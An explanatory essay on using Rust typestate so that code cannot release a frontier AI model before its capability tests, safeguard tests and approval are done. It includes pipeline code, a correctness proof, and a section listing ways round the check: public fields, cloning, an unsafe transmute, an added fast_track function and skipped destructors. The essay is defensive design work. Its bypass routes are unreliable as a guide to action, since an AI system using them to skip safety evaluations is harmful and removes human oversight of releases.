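# Using typestate to stop an AI model being released before its safety evaluations are complete

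## Release, evaluation and typestate: the terms of the question

Typestate is a programming-language technique that makes the stage an object has reached part of the object's type, so that a compiler can reject a program that performs operations on the object in the wrong order. Programmers use it for things like files and network connections, which must be opened before they are read. It might also be useful to developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, who have said they will test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. If the software that carries a model from training to release used typestate, code that released an untested model would fail to compile.

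Using typestate to block a model's release until its safety evaluations are complete is a proposal. No laboratory appears to have published a description of such a release pipeline, and no researcher appears to have published a design for one. The literature on typestate goes back forty years and the literature on company safety policies is much newer, but little work connects them. They are hard to combine because a compiler can check the part of "evaluated before release" that concerns the program, but not the part that concerns people, files and institutions.

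### From a trained model to a release

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. The developer saves many versions of this file during training, called checkpoints. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and produces more checkpoints. The developer picks a candidate, tests it, builds protections around it and decides whether to release it, which means making it available outside the company, either as a service or by publishing the weights. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff, and it often begins before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life in much the same way, into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

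An evaluation stage is a named set of tests, or a review, that a policy requires before release. Three stages are enough for present purposes:

1. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems.
2. Safeguard tests measure how well the protections (refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on access) hold up against people trying to get round them.
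3. The release decision is a review in which named people look at both sets of results and approve or refuse.

This sequence follows OpenAI's practice fairly closely. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A finding about capabilities also changes what the safeguards must achieve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that releasing it would therefore need stronger safeguards.

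METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. METR is a research group that also tests frontier models. Nine of the policies, all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, set the timing or frequency of evaluations. Nine also set conditions under which the company will halt a deployment, though the two groups of nine differ slightly.

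Typestate suits some of the timing rules better than others. Amazon's policy calls for evaluations during training and before the deployment of new frontier models. Google DeepMind's calls for a risk assessment for a new model's first external deployment, and for later versions only if their capabilities have materially grown. Typestate can express these rules because they concern the order of steps. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Typestate can't capture that kind of rule, because it depends on how much time has passed.

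Exemptions create a different problem. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, a model needs a comprehensive assessment only if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. The policy defines this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. A pipeline implementing this rule would need a permitted route to release that skips the comprehensive assessment, and somebody would have to decide which models qualify.

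Rules requiring evaluation before deployment have begun to cover internal use as well. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Any code that encoded such policies would also have to be updated as they changed. The survey quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the index in METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking.

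### Types and typestate

A compiler checks a program's text and translates it into instructions that a machine can execute. This happens at compile time, and the program then executes at run time. Much of the checking concerns types. A type classifies a value and so determines which operations make sense on it. For example, a program may divide one number by another, but not a customer's name by a date. The type system is the set of rules the compiler uses to reject some faulty programs before they run.

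The main attraction of compile-time checking is coverage. A test exercises one route through the code, whereas a type error on any route stops the program from compiling, even if nobody would have thought to test that route. But the compiler checks only the program's text, so it can't verify what a disk will hold next month or whether somebody read a report before signing it.

Ordinary types also miss a class of mistakes. *Foundations of Typestate-Oriented Programming* (Garcia, Tanter and colleagues, 2014) points out that in most languages an object keeps the same type throughout its life, although the operations that make sense on it change. For example, a program can read a file only while it is open. If open and closed files share the type `File`, the compiler will accept a program that reads a closed file, and the mistake will appear only at run time, if at all.

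Typestate splits that single type according to the file's state. In schematic form:

```
open   :  Path        ->  File<Open>
read   :  File<Open>  ->  File<Open>, plus some data
close  :  File<Open>  ->  File<Closed>
```

Each line shows what an operation takes and returns. `close` is a transition, meaning that it consumes an object in one state and returns it in another. Since `read` takes only a `File<Open>`, a program that closes a file and then tries to read it does not compile. For a model release, the object would be a checkpoint, its states would run from untested to approved, and the release operation would take only an approved checkpoint.

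The idea of typestate comes from IBM's Watson Research Center. In 1983, Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* described NIL, a language in which programs communicate by passing messages. A program allocates a message, fills in its fields and sends it, and may not touch the message after that. Strom gave examples of code that follows ordinary typing rules but is still wrong, such as a program that discards a message another process is already using, or one that reads a field it has never filled.

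NIL's compiler catches these errors by tracking the state of each variable. Every type has a finite-state grammar, which defines a set of states, the operations allowed in each, and the state each operation leads to. The compiler starts every variable as uninitialized and works through the program statement by statement, updating the states. It rejects the program if the current state does not allow an operation, or if two branches meet at the same statement with a variable in different states.

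Suppose a release pipeline runs the dangerous-capability tests only when a certain setting is on, and both branches then continue to the release step. Under Strom's rule about branches, that program is illegal whether the setting is on or off. The rule also makes the compiler reject some programs that could never misbehave. Strom accepted this, arguing that there is always a clearer way to write them.

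Strom acknowledged that run-time checks could provide the same security. He preferred compile-time checks partly because they save memory and processing, and partly because they catch faults that might otherwise surface only after the software had spread widely and become part of a critical application. The savings hardly matter for a release pipeline, which runs so rarely that it could include any number of run-time checks. The case for typestate there has to rest on catching faults early and on making it hard to leave a check out by accident.

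Three years later, in *Typestate*, Strom and Yemini (1986) presented the concept as a refinement of type. An object's type determines which operations a program may ever perform on it, and its typestate determines which of those are allowed in a particular context. They targeted code that is "syntactically legal but semantically undefined", meaning that each instruction is well formed but meaningless given the state the object is in. Their work dealt mainly with whether variables had received a proper initial value. Garcia and colleagues recount that later researchers extended the method to the protocols that objects in larger programs must follow.

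### Ownership, and typestate in Rust

Typestate depends on controlling how many references to an object exist. If a program holds two references to one file and closes the file through one of them, the other still has the type of an open file, which is now wrong. *Law and Order for Typestate with Borrowing* (Saffrich, Nishida and Thiemann, 2024) explains that early typestate systems therefore required ownership, meaning that only one reference to the object exists at any moment and passing the object to a function hands that reference over.

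Languages can enforce this by limiting how often a program may use a value. A program may use an affine value at most once and must use a linear value exactly once. Both rules stop a program from using the old `File<Open>` after `close` has consumed it. Only the linear rule also stops a program from abandoning the file without closing it. In Saffrich and colleagues' system, the type of an open file is a pattern of permitted operations, written `(r|w)*c`, meaning any number of reads and writes followed by one close. The type checker rejects code that never reaches the close.

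Rust, a language now widely used for systems software, once had typestate built in. A programmer could declare a predicate such as `is_open` for a file and test it at run time with a `check` statement. If the test succeeded, the compiler treated the file as open from that point on. Users were unhappy with the feature. Graydon Hoare (2011), who created Rust, replied to one of them on the developers' mailing list that typestate was unfinished and that, if it proved unusable for anything interesting, the team was "more likely to remove it altogether" than to make it much more powerful.

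The Rust team removed typestate in version 0.4, well before version 1.0. Walton (2012), in *Typestate Is Dead, Long Live Typestate!*, said the main reason was lack of use, but also described a technical problem with letting an object change type in place. If a loop uses a file and then closes it, the file is open on the first pass and closed on the second, so the same line of code may have to mean two different things.

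Walton's more lasting point was that Rust had since gained features that could imitate the typestate it had lost. The programmer puts the state into the type, as in `File<Open>`, and makes the file impossible to copy. Closing the file then moves it, and the compiler rejects any later use because moved values in Rust are affine, meaning they can be used at most once. A private field prevents code outside the module that defines files from creating an open one. The pattern is now commonly taught, and Rust Embedded's *Typestate Programming* introduces it to people who write software for small devices.

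### Order, occurrence and quality

A promise to evaluate a model before release contains three separate claims, and typestate bears on them very unevenly.

The claim about order is that every route through the program to release passes through the evaluation steps first. Typestate can establish this for all routes at once. But the claim applies only if the program reaches release, so a program that evaluates nothing and releases nothing satisfies it, as does one that sits idle while an employee uploads the weights by some other means.

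A stronger claim is that the evaluation will actually happen. An affine language does not guarantee this, because a program may take a checkpoint halfway through its tests and then drop it. *Retrofitting Typestates into Rust* (Duarte and Ravara, 2021) presents a tool that generates typestate code from a short specification. The tool marks each transition so that the compiler issues a warning if the program ignores the result, but the program still compiles. A linear type would be stricter, because the program would have to use the checkpoint. But developers abandon models for good reasons, so a workable pipeline needs a way to retire a checkpoint. The compiler could then guarantee only that the program's final step for each checkpoint is either release after evaluation or retirement. This guarantee also depends on somebody running the program to the end.

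A program can also call an evaluation function without an evaluation being carried out. In Walton's file example, the function that turns a file into a `File<Open>` first tests at run time whether the file is open. If that test were deleted, the program would still compile, with the same types. The type shows only that the function returned, so whoever writes and reviews the function has to make sure that it performs the check.

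The quality of an evaluation is a separate question, because a careless test can return a checkpoint of the same type as a thorough one. According to METR, evaluations may significantly underestimate what a model can do unless the testers make a dedicated effort to draw out its full abilities. For instance, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may look harmless until someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the result of any one-time capability test as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, and leaves the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

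Numerical criteria make the question somewhat easier to check in a program. The xAI policy in METR's survey requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry before it is deployed. A pipeline could compute that rate at run time and block a checkpoint that doesn't meet the criterion. People would still have to judge whether one in twenty is low enough, and whether the questions resemble those a determined attacker would ask.

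## A release pipeline in Rust and what the compiler refuses

The standard Rust textbook includes a small program structured almost like a release pipeline. *Implementing an Object-Oriented Design Pattern*, a chapter in Brown University's edition of the book, describes a blog where every post starts as a draft, goes to review and appears in public only after approval. The chapter has two versions of the program, one with run-time checks and one with typestate.

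In the run-time version, every post has the type `Post`, and a private field records its stage. Calling `approve` on a draft has no effect, and asking for the text of an unapproved post returns an empty string. Unreviewed text stays private, but a programmer who calls the functions in the wrong order gets no error message and may notice the mistake only when a page is blank.

The typestate version gives each stage its own type: `DraftPost`, `PendingReviewPost` and `Post`. Only `Post` has a method for reading the text, so code that tries to display a draft does not compile. As Brown University explains, a program can get a `Post` only by calling `approve` on a `PendingReviewPost`, which it can get only by calling `request_review` on a `DraftPost`.

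### The pipeline in code

A release pipeline works the same way but needs more stages. Crichton points out that if each stage has its own type, the programmer has to manage one object as several types. The code below instead uses a single type, `Model<S>`, whose parameter `S` names the state, like the earlier `File<Open>`. Each `Model` value stands for one checkpoint.

```rust
pub mod pipeline {
    use std::marker::PhantomData;

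    // One empty marker type for each state.
    pub struct Untested;
    pub struct Tested;        // capability tests finished
    pub struct Safeguarded;   // safeguard tests finished too
    pub struct Approved;      // reviewers agreed to release
    pub struct Released;

    pub struct Model<S> {
        weights: String,         // location of the checkpoint
        state: PhantomData<S>,   // exists only at compile time
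    }

    impl<S> Model<S> {
        // Private: gives a model a new state.
        fn relabel<T>(self) -> Model<T> {
            Model { weights: self.weights, state: PhantomData }
        }
    }

    impl Model<Untested> {
        pub fn register(weights: String) -> Self {
            Model { weights, state: PhantomData }
        }
        pub fn test_capabilities(self) -> Model<Tested> {
            // ...run the tests on self.weights...
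            self.relabel()
        }
    }

    impl Model<Tested> {
        pub fn test_safeguards(self) -> Model<Safeguarded> {
            // ...run the tests...
            self.relabel()
        }
    }

    impl Model<Safeguarded> {
        pub fn approve(self) -> Model<Approved> {
            // ...collect the reviewers' decision...
            self.relabel()
        }
    }

    impl Model<Approved> {
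        pub fn release(self) -> Model<Released> {
            // ...publish the checkpoint...
            self.relabel()
        }
    }
}
```

In Rust, `pub` makes an item available outside its module, and `impl Model<Tested>` defines the operations available on a tested model. A function that takes plain `self` consumes the model, which every transition must do. `PhantomData` is a marker that takes up no memory, so the state is not present in the compiled program.

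A program that follows the policy looks like this:

```rust
use pipeline::Model;

fn main() {
    let model = Model::register("checkpoint-0412".to_string());
    let model = model.test_capabilities();
    let model = model.test_safeguards();
    let model = model.approve();
    model.release();
}
```

The pipeline's safety check depends on keeping some items private by not marking them `pub`. As in the file example, private fields stop code outside the module from constructing a `Model<Approved>` directly. Trying to do so produces the error that Rust's *Error code E0451* describes. The function `relabel` is also private because it can put any model into any state. If it were public, code outside the module could approve an untested model by calling `model.relabel::<Approved>()`.

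Cliffle's *The Typestate Pattern in Rust* describes the pattern as almost obvious in Rust but very difficult in most other languages. Many of those languages have no way to make the old state's operations unavailable after a transition, so the variable that held the untested model would still be usable after the tests.

The textbook also sets an exercise in requiring two approvals before publication, which applies directly to model releases. With one more state between `Safeguarded` and `Approved`, the compiler could guarantee two calls to approval functions, but not that two people had approved, because one engineer can write both calls.

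### Two programs that fail to compile

This program tries to release a model immediately after registering it:

```rust
fn main() {
    let model = Model::register("checkpoint-0412".to_string());
    model.release();   // error E0599: no such method
}
```

The variable `model` has the type `Model<Untested>`. The compiler finds no `release` method on that type, because the module defines `release` only for `Model<Approved>`. Rust's *Error code E0599* describes the general error of calling a method on a type that doesn't implement it. The compiler needs no special rules about evaluations or releases to catch the mistake.

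The next program uses a model that a transition has already consumed:

```rust
fn main() {
    let model = Model::register("checkpoint-0412".to_string());
    let tested = model.test_capabilities();
    let again = model.test_capabilities();   // error E0382: moved value
}
```

Here the method exists and the type is right, but the first call took ownership of the model, so the variable `model` no longer holds anything. Rust's *Error code E0382* covers any use of a variable after its contents have moved elsewhere. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) relies on the same rule to stop a program from calling a consuming transition twice on one value.

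Without this rule, a program could evaluate the same value repeatedly and keep whichever result suited its author. But the rule applies to values, not files, so a program can call `register` twice with the same checkpoint and get two untested models. Both must still be tested, but the team gets a second attempt at passing.

### Failed evaluations

So far every evaluation leads to the next stage, but a real one can fail, and its result isn't available at compile time. The transition therefore has to return one of two outcomes, and the calling code has to handle both. Rust expresses this with an `enum`, a type whose values take one of several listed forms.

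```rust
pub struct Held;   // failed an evaluation

pub enum Outcome<Next> {
    Passed(Model<Next>),
    Failed(Model<Held>),
}

impl Model<Tested> {
    pub fn test_safeguards(self) -> Outcome<Safeguarded> {
        if safeguards_hold(&self.weights) {   // decided at run time
            Outcome::Passed(self.relabel())
        } else {
            Outcome::Failed(self.relabel())
        }
    }
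}

impl Model<Held> {
    pub fn restart(self) -> Model<Untested> { self.relabel() }
    pub fn retire(self) { /* ...archive the checkpoint... */ }
}
```

The calling code must now find out which outcome it has before it can go on:

```rust
match model.test_safeguards() {
    Outcome::Passed(model) => { model.approve().release(); }
    Outcome::Failed(model) => model.retire(),
}
```

A held model has no `approve` or `release` method. It can only be retired or sent back to the beginning, for example after engineers have improved the safeguards. Duarte and Ravara use the same technique for a smart light bulb that sometimes turns off when its owner tries to change its colour. They point out that an enumeration forces the programmer to match against both cases. But Rust also has shorter forms, such as `if let`, that handle only the passing case and drop the failed model, which is careless but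 can't lead to a release.

The release decision can have the same two outcomes. Dangerous-capability tests need a slightly different design, because a worrying result changes what the safeguards must achieve but does not necessarily stop the release. The test function could return a `Model<HighRisk>` when the model crosses a threshold, and that type could offer only a stricter safeguard test. The result at run time would determine which type the function returned, and the compiler would reject code that skipped the stricter test for a `Model<HighRisk>`.

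### Evaluations in any order

Policies often require several evaluations that can be done in any order. Suppose a model needs tests of biology, cyber and autonomy, where autonomy means the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. Each test is either pending or done, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A programmer who wrote a separate function for each transition would need twelve, because each of the three tests can finish with the other two in any of four combinations of pending and done.

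Generic types reduce the twelve functions to three. The state becomes a group of three flags, and each transition changes one flag and leaves the others alone:

```rust
pub struct Pending;
pub struct Done;

// The flags are (biology, cyber, autonomy).
impl Model<(Pending, Pending, Pending)> {
    pub fn register(weights: String) -> Self {
        Model { weights, state: PhantomData }
    }
}

impl<C, A> Model<(Pending, C, A)> {
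    pub fn finish_biology(self) -> Model<(Done, C, A)> { self.relabel() }
}
impl<B, A> Model<(B, Pending, A)> {
    pub fn finish_cyber(self) -> Model<(B, Done, A)> { self.relabel() }
}
impl<B, C> Model<(B, C, Pending)> {
    pub fn finish_autonomy(self) -> Model<(B, C, Done)> { self.relabel() }
}

impl Model<(Done, Done, Done)> {
    pub fn release(self) -> Model<Released> { self.relabel() }
}
```

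In `finish_biology`, `C` and `A` stand for any values of the other two flags, so the function exists in all four states where biology is pending. It returns those two flags unchanged. `release` exists in only one of the eight states. If a program calls `release` after finishing only biology and cyber, the compiler reports error E0599, as in the untested case.

With n evaluations there are 2ⁿ states and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ transitions between them, but the programmer writes only n functions. For ten evaluations, ten short functions would cover all 5,120 transitions among 1,024 states.

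Much of this saving disappears if the program has to keep models in different states together. A service that tracks forty checkpoints might store them in one list, but all the elements of a Rust list must have the same type. Wuyts's *State Machines III* illustrates the problem with a traffic light that changes on a timer. The green light and the yellow light have different types, so a variable that holds the green light can't later hold the yellow one. The usual remedy is a wrapper `enum` with a case for every state, and Wuyts needed about fifty lines for three states. Ten evaluations would need a wrapper with 1,024 cases. Duarte and Ravara's tool generates such wrappers, but somebody still has to write the code that handles each case. A pipeline that processes one checkpoint from start to finish avoids the problem.

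### Tying a report to one model

The three-flag version lets tests finish in any order, but they can't run at the same time if each one has to consume the model. Rust solves this with borrowing. A function that takes `&self` reads a value without consuming it, and several such functions can borrow the same value at once. In the file operations that Saffrich and colleagues describe, reading and writing likewise only borrow the file, while closing it requires ownership.

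A test that borrows a model can't move it to the next state, so it returns a separate report, and a later step takes the model and its reports together. If all biology reports have the same type, a program can then submit last month's report with this month's checkpoint by mistake.

*Ghosts of Departed Proofs (Functional Pearl)* (Noonan, 2018) solves a similar problem in Haskell. A standard function merges two sorted lists into one, but it works only if both were sorted by the same ordering rule. If one list is ascending and the other descending, the function can return a wrongly ordered list without reporting an error. Noonan's library gives each ordering rule a type-level name, which appears only in the types. The type of a sorted list includes the name of the rule that sorted it, and the merge function accepts two lists only if both names match the rule supplied with them.

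The method works only if the programmer can't choose the names. In Noonan's example of what goes wrong otherwise, a user attaches the name `Simon` to both the ascending and the descending rule. The program compiles, merges two incompatible lists and returns 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Noonan's library therefore generates the name. The user supplies a function that must work for any name, and the library runs it with a new one.

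Yanovski, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *GhostCell*, use the same technique in Rust, where it goes by the name of branding. A Rust lifetime normally records how long a reference stays valid. Here it serves as the name. Applied to models and reports, branding looks like this:

```rust
pub mod evidence {
    use std::marker::PhantomData;

    // A name that exists only in the types.
    struct Name<'id>(PhantomData<fn(&'id ()) -> &'id ()>);

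    pub struct Named<'id>  { weights: String, name: Name<'id> }
    pub struct Report<'id> { score: f64, name: Name<'id> }

    // Gives a checkpoint a fresh name and passes it to `f`.
    pub fn with_name<R>(
        weights: String,
        f: impl for<'a> FnOnce(Named<'a>) -> R,
    ) -> R {
        f(Named { weights, name: Name(PhantomData) })
    }

    impl<'id> Named<'id> {
        pub fn evaluate(&self) -> Report<'id> {
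            let score = 0.97;   // stands in for a real test
            Report { score, name: Name(PhantomData) }
        }
        pub fn release(self, report: Report<'id>) { /* ... */ }
    }
}
```

The phrase `for<'a>` means that `f` must accept a model with any name, so the author of `f` has no way to pick one. A program that mixes up its evidence now fails to compile:

```rust
with_name(old_weights, |old| {
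    with_name(new_weights, |new| {
        let report = old.evaluate();
        new.release(report);   // rejected: the names differ
    })
});
```

`Name` needs its odd-looking definition. Google's *PhantomData and Lifetime Subtyping (Branding 2/4)*, a page from the company's Rust course, shows that code mixing two names compiles if the marker is the simpler `&'id ()`. Rust can treat two lifetimes as equal over the stretch where they overlap, which is usually helpful but here removes the distinction between the names. The marker has to prevent any such conversion. Google's *Branded Types in Action (Branding 4/4)* does this with a raw pointer. The function type used above has the same effect and also lets tests on different threads share the model.

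Yanovski and colleagues proved that two libraries built on branding are safe and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq, which is good evidence that branding itself is sound. Although the code is short, the proof required them to change an existing mathematical model of Rust, because branding uses lifetimes for a purpose that the designers of lifetimes never intended.

Names connect a report to a model only within one run of one program, and the compiler erases them from the finished code. Noonan counts the erasure as an advantage, since the checks add no run-time overhead. But an auditor who examined the running program would find no sign of the names, and a deployment program that started a week later would need another form of evidence. Names also don't remove the need to trust whoever wrote the module, because in Noonan's design the library's author can introduce any claim as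 an axiom.

### The guarantee as a theorem

To state exactly what the types guarantee, it helps to draw the pipeline as a graph. Each state is a point. An arrow leads from one state to another if the module has a public function that takes a model in the former and can return it in the latter. With the held state included, the pipeline has this graph:

```
Untested --> Tested --> Safeguarded --> Approved --> Released
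    ^           |
    |           v
    +--------- Held
```

A model's history is the list of states it has passed through since `register` created it.

**Theorem.** In any run of a program that compiles, the history of every value of type `Model<S>` is a path through the state graph from `Untested` to `S`.

The proof is by induction on the number of completed calls to the module's public functions. The private fields prevent code outside the module from making a model, so no models exist before the first call and the claim is vacuously true.

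Now suppose the claim holds after n calls. If the next call is to `register`, the new model's history is the single state `Untested`, which is a path with no arrows. If the next call is a transition from `S` to `T`, the function receives a value of type `Model<S>`, whose history is a path from `Untested` to `S`. The returned model's history is that path with `T` added to the end, which is also a path because the graph has an arrow from `S` to `T`. A call to `retire` returns no model. Between calls, other code can move, store, lend or drop a model, but can't change its state or create another. The claim therefore holds after n + 1 calls, which completes the proof.

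The shape of this particular graph makes early release impossible. The only arrow into `Released` comes from `Approved`, the only arrow into `Approved` comes from `Safeguarded`, and the only arrow into `Safeguarded` comes from `Tested`, so every released model has passed through those three states. If it failed a test along the way, it returned to `Untested` and went through every stage again. In the three-flag version, only `finish_biology` can change the biology flag to done, and each of the other two flags also has only one function that can change it to done. Every path to release therefore includes all three evaluations, in one of six orders.

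Each transition consumes the model value it receives, so code can't pass that value to a second transition. This also guarantees that one call to `register` leads to at most one release.

### When the assumptions fail

These results depend on private constructors, no duplication of models, no unsafe code and no edits to the state definitions. They also depend on the compiler having no relevant bugs and on each evaluation function running a real evaluation.

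If the fields become public, the proof fails at its first step, because any part of the program can then construct an approved model that has not passed through any earlier state.

If a programmer makes `Model` and its state markers cloneable, the theorem about paths still holds, because a copy of an untested model is still untested and has to pass the tests. But cloning removes the guarantee of one release per registration and the ability to withdraw an approval. If the pipeline had a function that moved an approved model back to `Held`, a program could clone the model first and release the clone, leaving one value held and another released for the same checkpoint. Copying the weights file has no effect on the types.

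Unsafe code is more serious. Rust has a keyword, `unsafe`, that permits operations the compiler can't check, and one of these reinterprets a value as another type:

```rust
let approved: Model<Approved> =
    unsafe { std::mem::transmute(untested) };
```

This line turns an untested model into an approved one without calling any function in the module. If a team puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of its own package, the compiler will reject the line. But that setting doesn't apply to the outside packages the program uses, and banning unsafe code everywhere is impractical. Yanovski and colleagues note that even the linked list in Rust's standard library uses it. In their view, a library's developer must prove that its unsafe operations are safe under every possible use by well-typed code.

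The remaining assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose somebody adds this function to the module:

```rust
impl Model<Untested> {
    pub fn fast_track(self) -> Model<Approved> { self.relabel() }
}
```

The program compiles and the theorem still holds, because every released model's history is a path through the graph. But the graph now has an arrow from `Untested` to `Approved`. The compiler checks the program only against the module's current rules, so it can't detect that they have changed.

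An engineer in a hurry, with no bad intent, could remove a restriction in the release module by following Rust's documentation for the compiler error that the restriction produced. The advice there is sensible for ordinary code. For a missing method (E0599), the suggested fix is to implement the method. For private fields (E0451), it is to make them public or write a function that creates the object. For a moved value (E0382), the options include making the type cloneable.

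The practical defence is to control who can edit the module. It is short, perhaps a hundred lines, and the compiler checks all the code that uses it. A company can require specialist review for changes to those lines and leave the rest of the pipeline to ordinary review. Google applies this principle widely. According to *Safe Coding*, its engineers confine risky operations to small modules that experts examine closely, and the type checker verifies how other code uses them. The paper reports that this has nearly eliminated two common kinds of web vulnerability at Google, cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

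Some of the review could be automatic. Duarte and Ravara's tool builds the state graph from the programmer's specification and reports an error if some state is unreachable or has no route to an end state. It would not report an error for `fast_track`, because every state would still be reachable and have a route to an end state. But a similar search would find the problem by deleting `Tested` from the graph and checking whether `Released` is still reachable from `Untested`. The tool also exports the graph as a diagram, which safety staff who don't read Rust could compare with the written policy.

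### Unfinished evaluations

The theorem describes what has already happened to the models that exist. It doesn't promise that any evaluation will finish. This program compiles, with a warning about an unused variable:

```rust
fn main() {
    let model = Model::register("checkpoint-0412".to_string());
    let tested = model.test_capabilities();
    // The program ends, and Rust drops the half-tested model.
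}
```

Rust's values are affine, so the program can drop the model. That can't cause an early release, because `release` needs an approved model and dropping a tested one doesn't produce an approved one. Google's *Typestate Pattern* (2025) makes a similar point about a program that writes structured records. If the programmer forgets to finish a record, Rust drops the incomplete output with it, so none of it can reach the rest of the system.

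An abandoned evaluation can still matter, because a capability test might find something alarming just before the program drops the model, and the finding would go unreported. A developer might reasonably want to require a recorded result for every evaluation that begins.

Rust's nearest substitute for such a rule is the drop bomb. When Rust drops a value, it normally runs clean-up code called a destructor. Google's *Drop Bombs* (2025) gives the example of a database transaction whose destructor stops the program with an error unless the programmer has committed the transaction. A model could carry a similar check, which `release` and `retire` would switch off. But the error occurs only at run time, after the program has already abandoned the evaluation.

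It may also fail to go off, because Rust doesn't guarantee that destructors run, as its *Leaking* explains. The standard function `mem::forget` consumes a value without running its destructor and can be called without unsafe code. Objects that refer to each other in a circle can have the same effect. Google's *Drop can be skipped* adds that if a second error occurs while the program is cleaning up after a first, Rust may skip the remaining destructors. ANSSI's *Memory management*, guidance from the French cybersecurity agency, forbids `mem::forget` in secure software and recommends an automatic check for it, but this doesn't prevent the other two failures.

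An early feature of Rust's standard library let a program start a second thread that used data belonging to the first, and relied on a destructor to make this safe. The program received a guard object whose destructor made the first thread wait until the second had finished. If the program discarded the guard without running its destructor, the first thread could delete the data while the second was still using it. The Rust developers replaced the feature with a different design. A release pipeline could repeat the mistake by giving an outside evaluator temporary access to a model and relying on a destructor to end it. An expiry date on the access key would be safer, because access would end even if the destructor never ran.

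Linear types would move more of this checking to compile time. According to a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Rust doesn't have them, and they would help with code that temporarily breaks a rule and must later restore it. In a language with linear types, the half-tested program above would fail to compile, and so would any error-handling branch that ended without a release or a retirement.

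*Obsidian* (2019), a typestate language for blockchain programs, has a `disown` operation for deliberately giving up ownership of an object. With an equivalent for models, abandoning one would appear as a line of code that a reviewer could question.

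## Typestate in working code: a retailer's backend, data-protection rules and compiler faults

Obsidian is also one of the few typestate languages that researchers have tested with programmers. In *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020), programmers using Obsidian completed more tasks correctly than those using Solidity, the established language for blockchain programs. The Obsidian group could use ownership effectively after a short training period, and the rules about assets, objects that a program must not lose, caught bugs that the programmers would probably have introduced otherwise. The study also found a risk in language features that weaken the compiler's checks. An operation for abandoning a model could be one of these, so a pipeline should have few such operations and its reviewers should know where they are.

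Ordering rules are common in real code. In *An Empirical Study of Object Protocols in the Wild*, Beckman, Kim and Aldrich (2011) looked for them in popular open-source Java programs totalling almost two million lines. About 7.2% of types had such a rule, and 13% of classes used a type that had one. By comparison, only 2.5% of the types in Java's own library use generics, a feature that Java supports directly. They concluded that tools for checking the rules would be widely applicable. These figures don't measure how often programmers break the rules.

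### Three components at Otto

*Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* is one of the few studies of design patterns in Rust. Leon Heuer wrote it as a bachelor's thesis with the German online retailer Otto. He rewrote three components of Otto's production systems without changing what they did, then compared the old and new versions using benchmarks, automatic measures of complexity, and interviews with four of Otto's Rust developers. Each developer had at least six years of programming experience and at least two years of experience with Rust.

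Heuer applied typestate to two of the three components. One builds the small panel on a product page that shows customers a benefit such as a limited sale. Its main function was 103 lines long and carried out a fixed sequence of steps, but the compiler would have accepted some of them in the wrong order. The other handles requests about returned orders. In the third, which supplies the discount tags on products, Heuer used a simpler pattern called a newtype. This wraps an ordinary value in a type that a program can create only by validating the value first.

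| Most complex function, before → after | Product panel (typestate) | Returned orders (typestate) | Discount tags (newtype) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 17 → 3 | 8 → 8 and 9 | 16 → 16 |
| Cognitive complexity | 8 → 0 | 8 → 7 | 17 → 8 |
| Maintainability index | 50 → 84 | 78 → 73 and 77 | 53 → 55 |
| Change in running time | −1.9% | −3.7% | +1.3% |

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and cognitive complexity also penalises nesting. Lower scores are better on both. Higher scores are better on the maintainability index, where 65 or less means the code is difficult to maintain. Where the table gives two numbers, the rewrite split the function in two. The changes in running time are all too small to distinguish from noise.

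The product panel's scores improved sharply, but mainly because the work moved out of the main function and into the transitions it calls. A programmer can split up a long function without using typestate, and one of the developers said the pattern would have helped less if the original code had already been split. The code for returned orders already had shorter functions, and its scores barely changed.

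In interviews, all four developers found both typestate versions easier to test, largely because a test of one step no longer has to imitate databases and services that only other steps need. They disagreed about whether typestate made the product panel less prone to errors. Two saw a significant improvement because the compiler now enforces the order of the steps. Of the two who saw no significant change, one thought the rewrite had merely spread the same logic over more functions, and the other pointed out that developers could still bypass the types. All four saw an improvement for returned orders, where a step can end in several ways.

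Heuer concludes that typestate improves "faultlessness and testability significantly". The claim about faultlessness rests on the developers' judgement, since the study did not count bugs before and after the change. Heuer also warns that familiarity with the old code could have biased the developers in either direction.

The main drawback was extra code. One step in the product panel grew from three lines to eleven once it had its own type and function signature. One developer complained that the additions hid the business logic, while two others found them easy to read. Moving or inserting a step also means changing the steps next to it. One developer considered this a disadvantage, but the others thought it useful that the code made people plan their changes.

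Typestate also forces programmers to name every state. One developer said this exposed problems in the business process, which programmers then had to settle with business staff. The people who write the safety policy for a release pipeline would face similar questions, such as whether a model that fails one test must repeat all of them.

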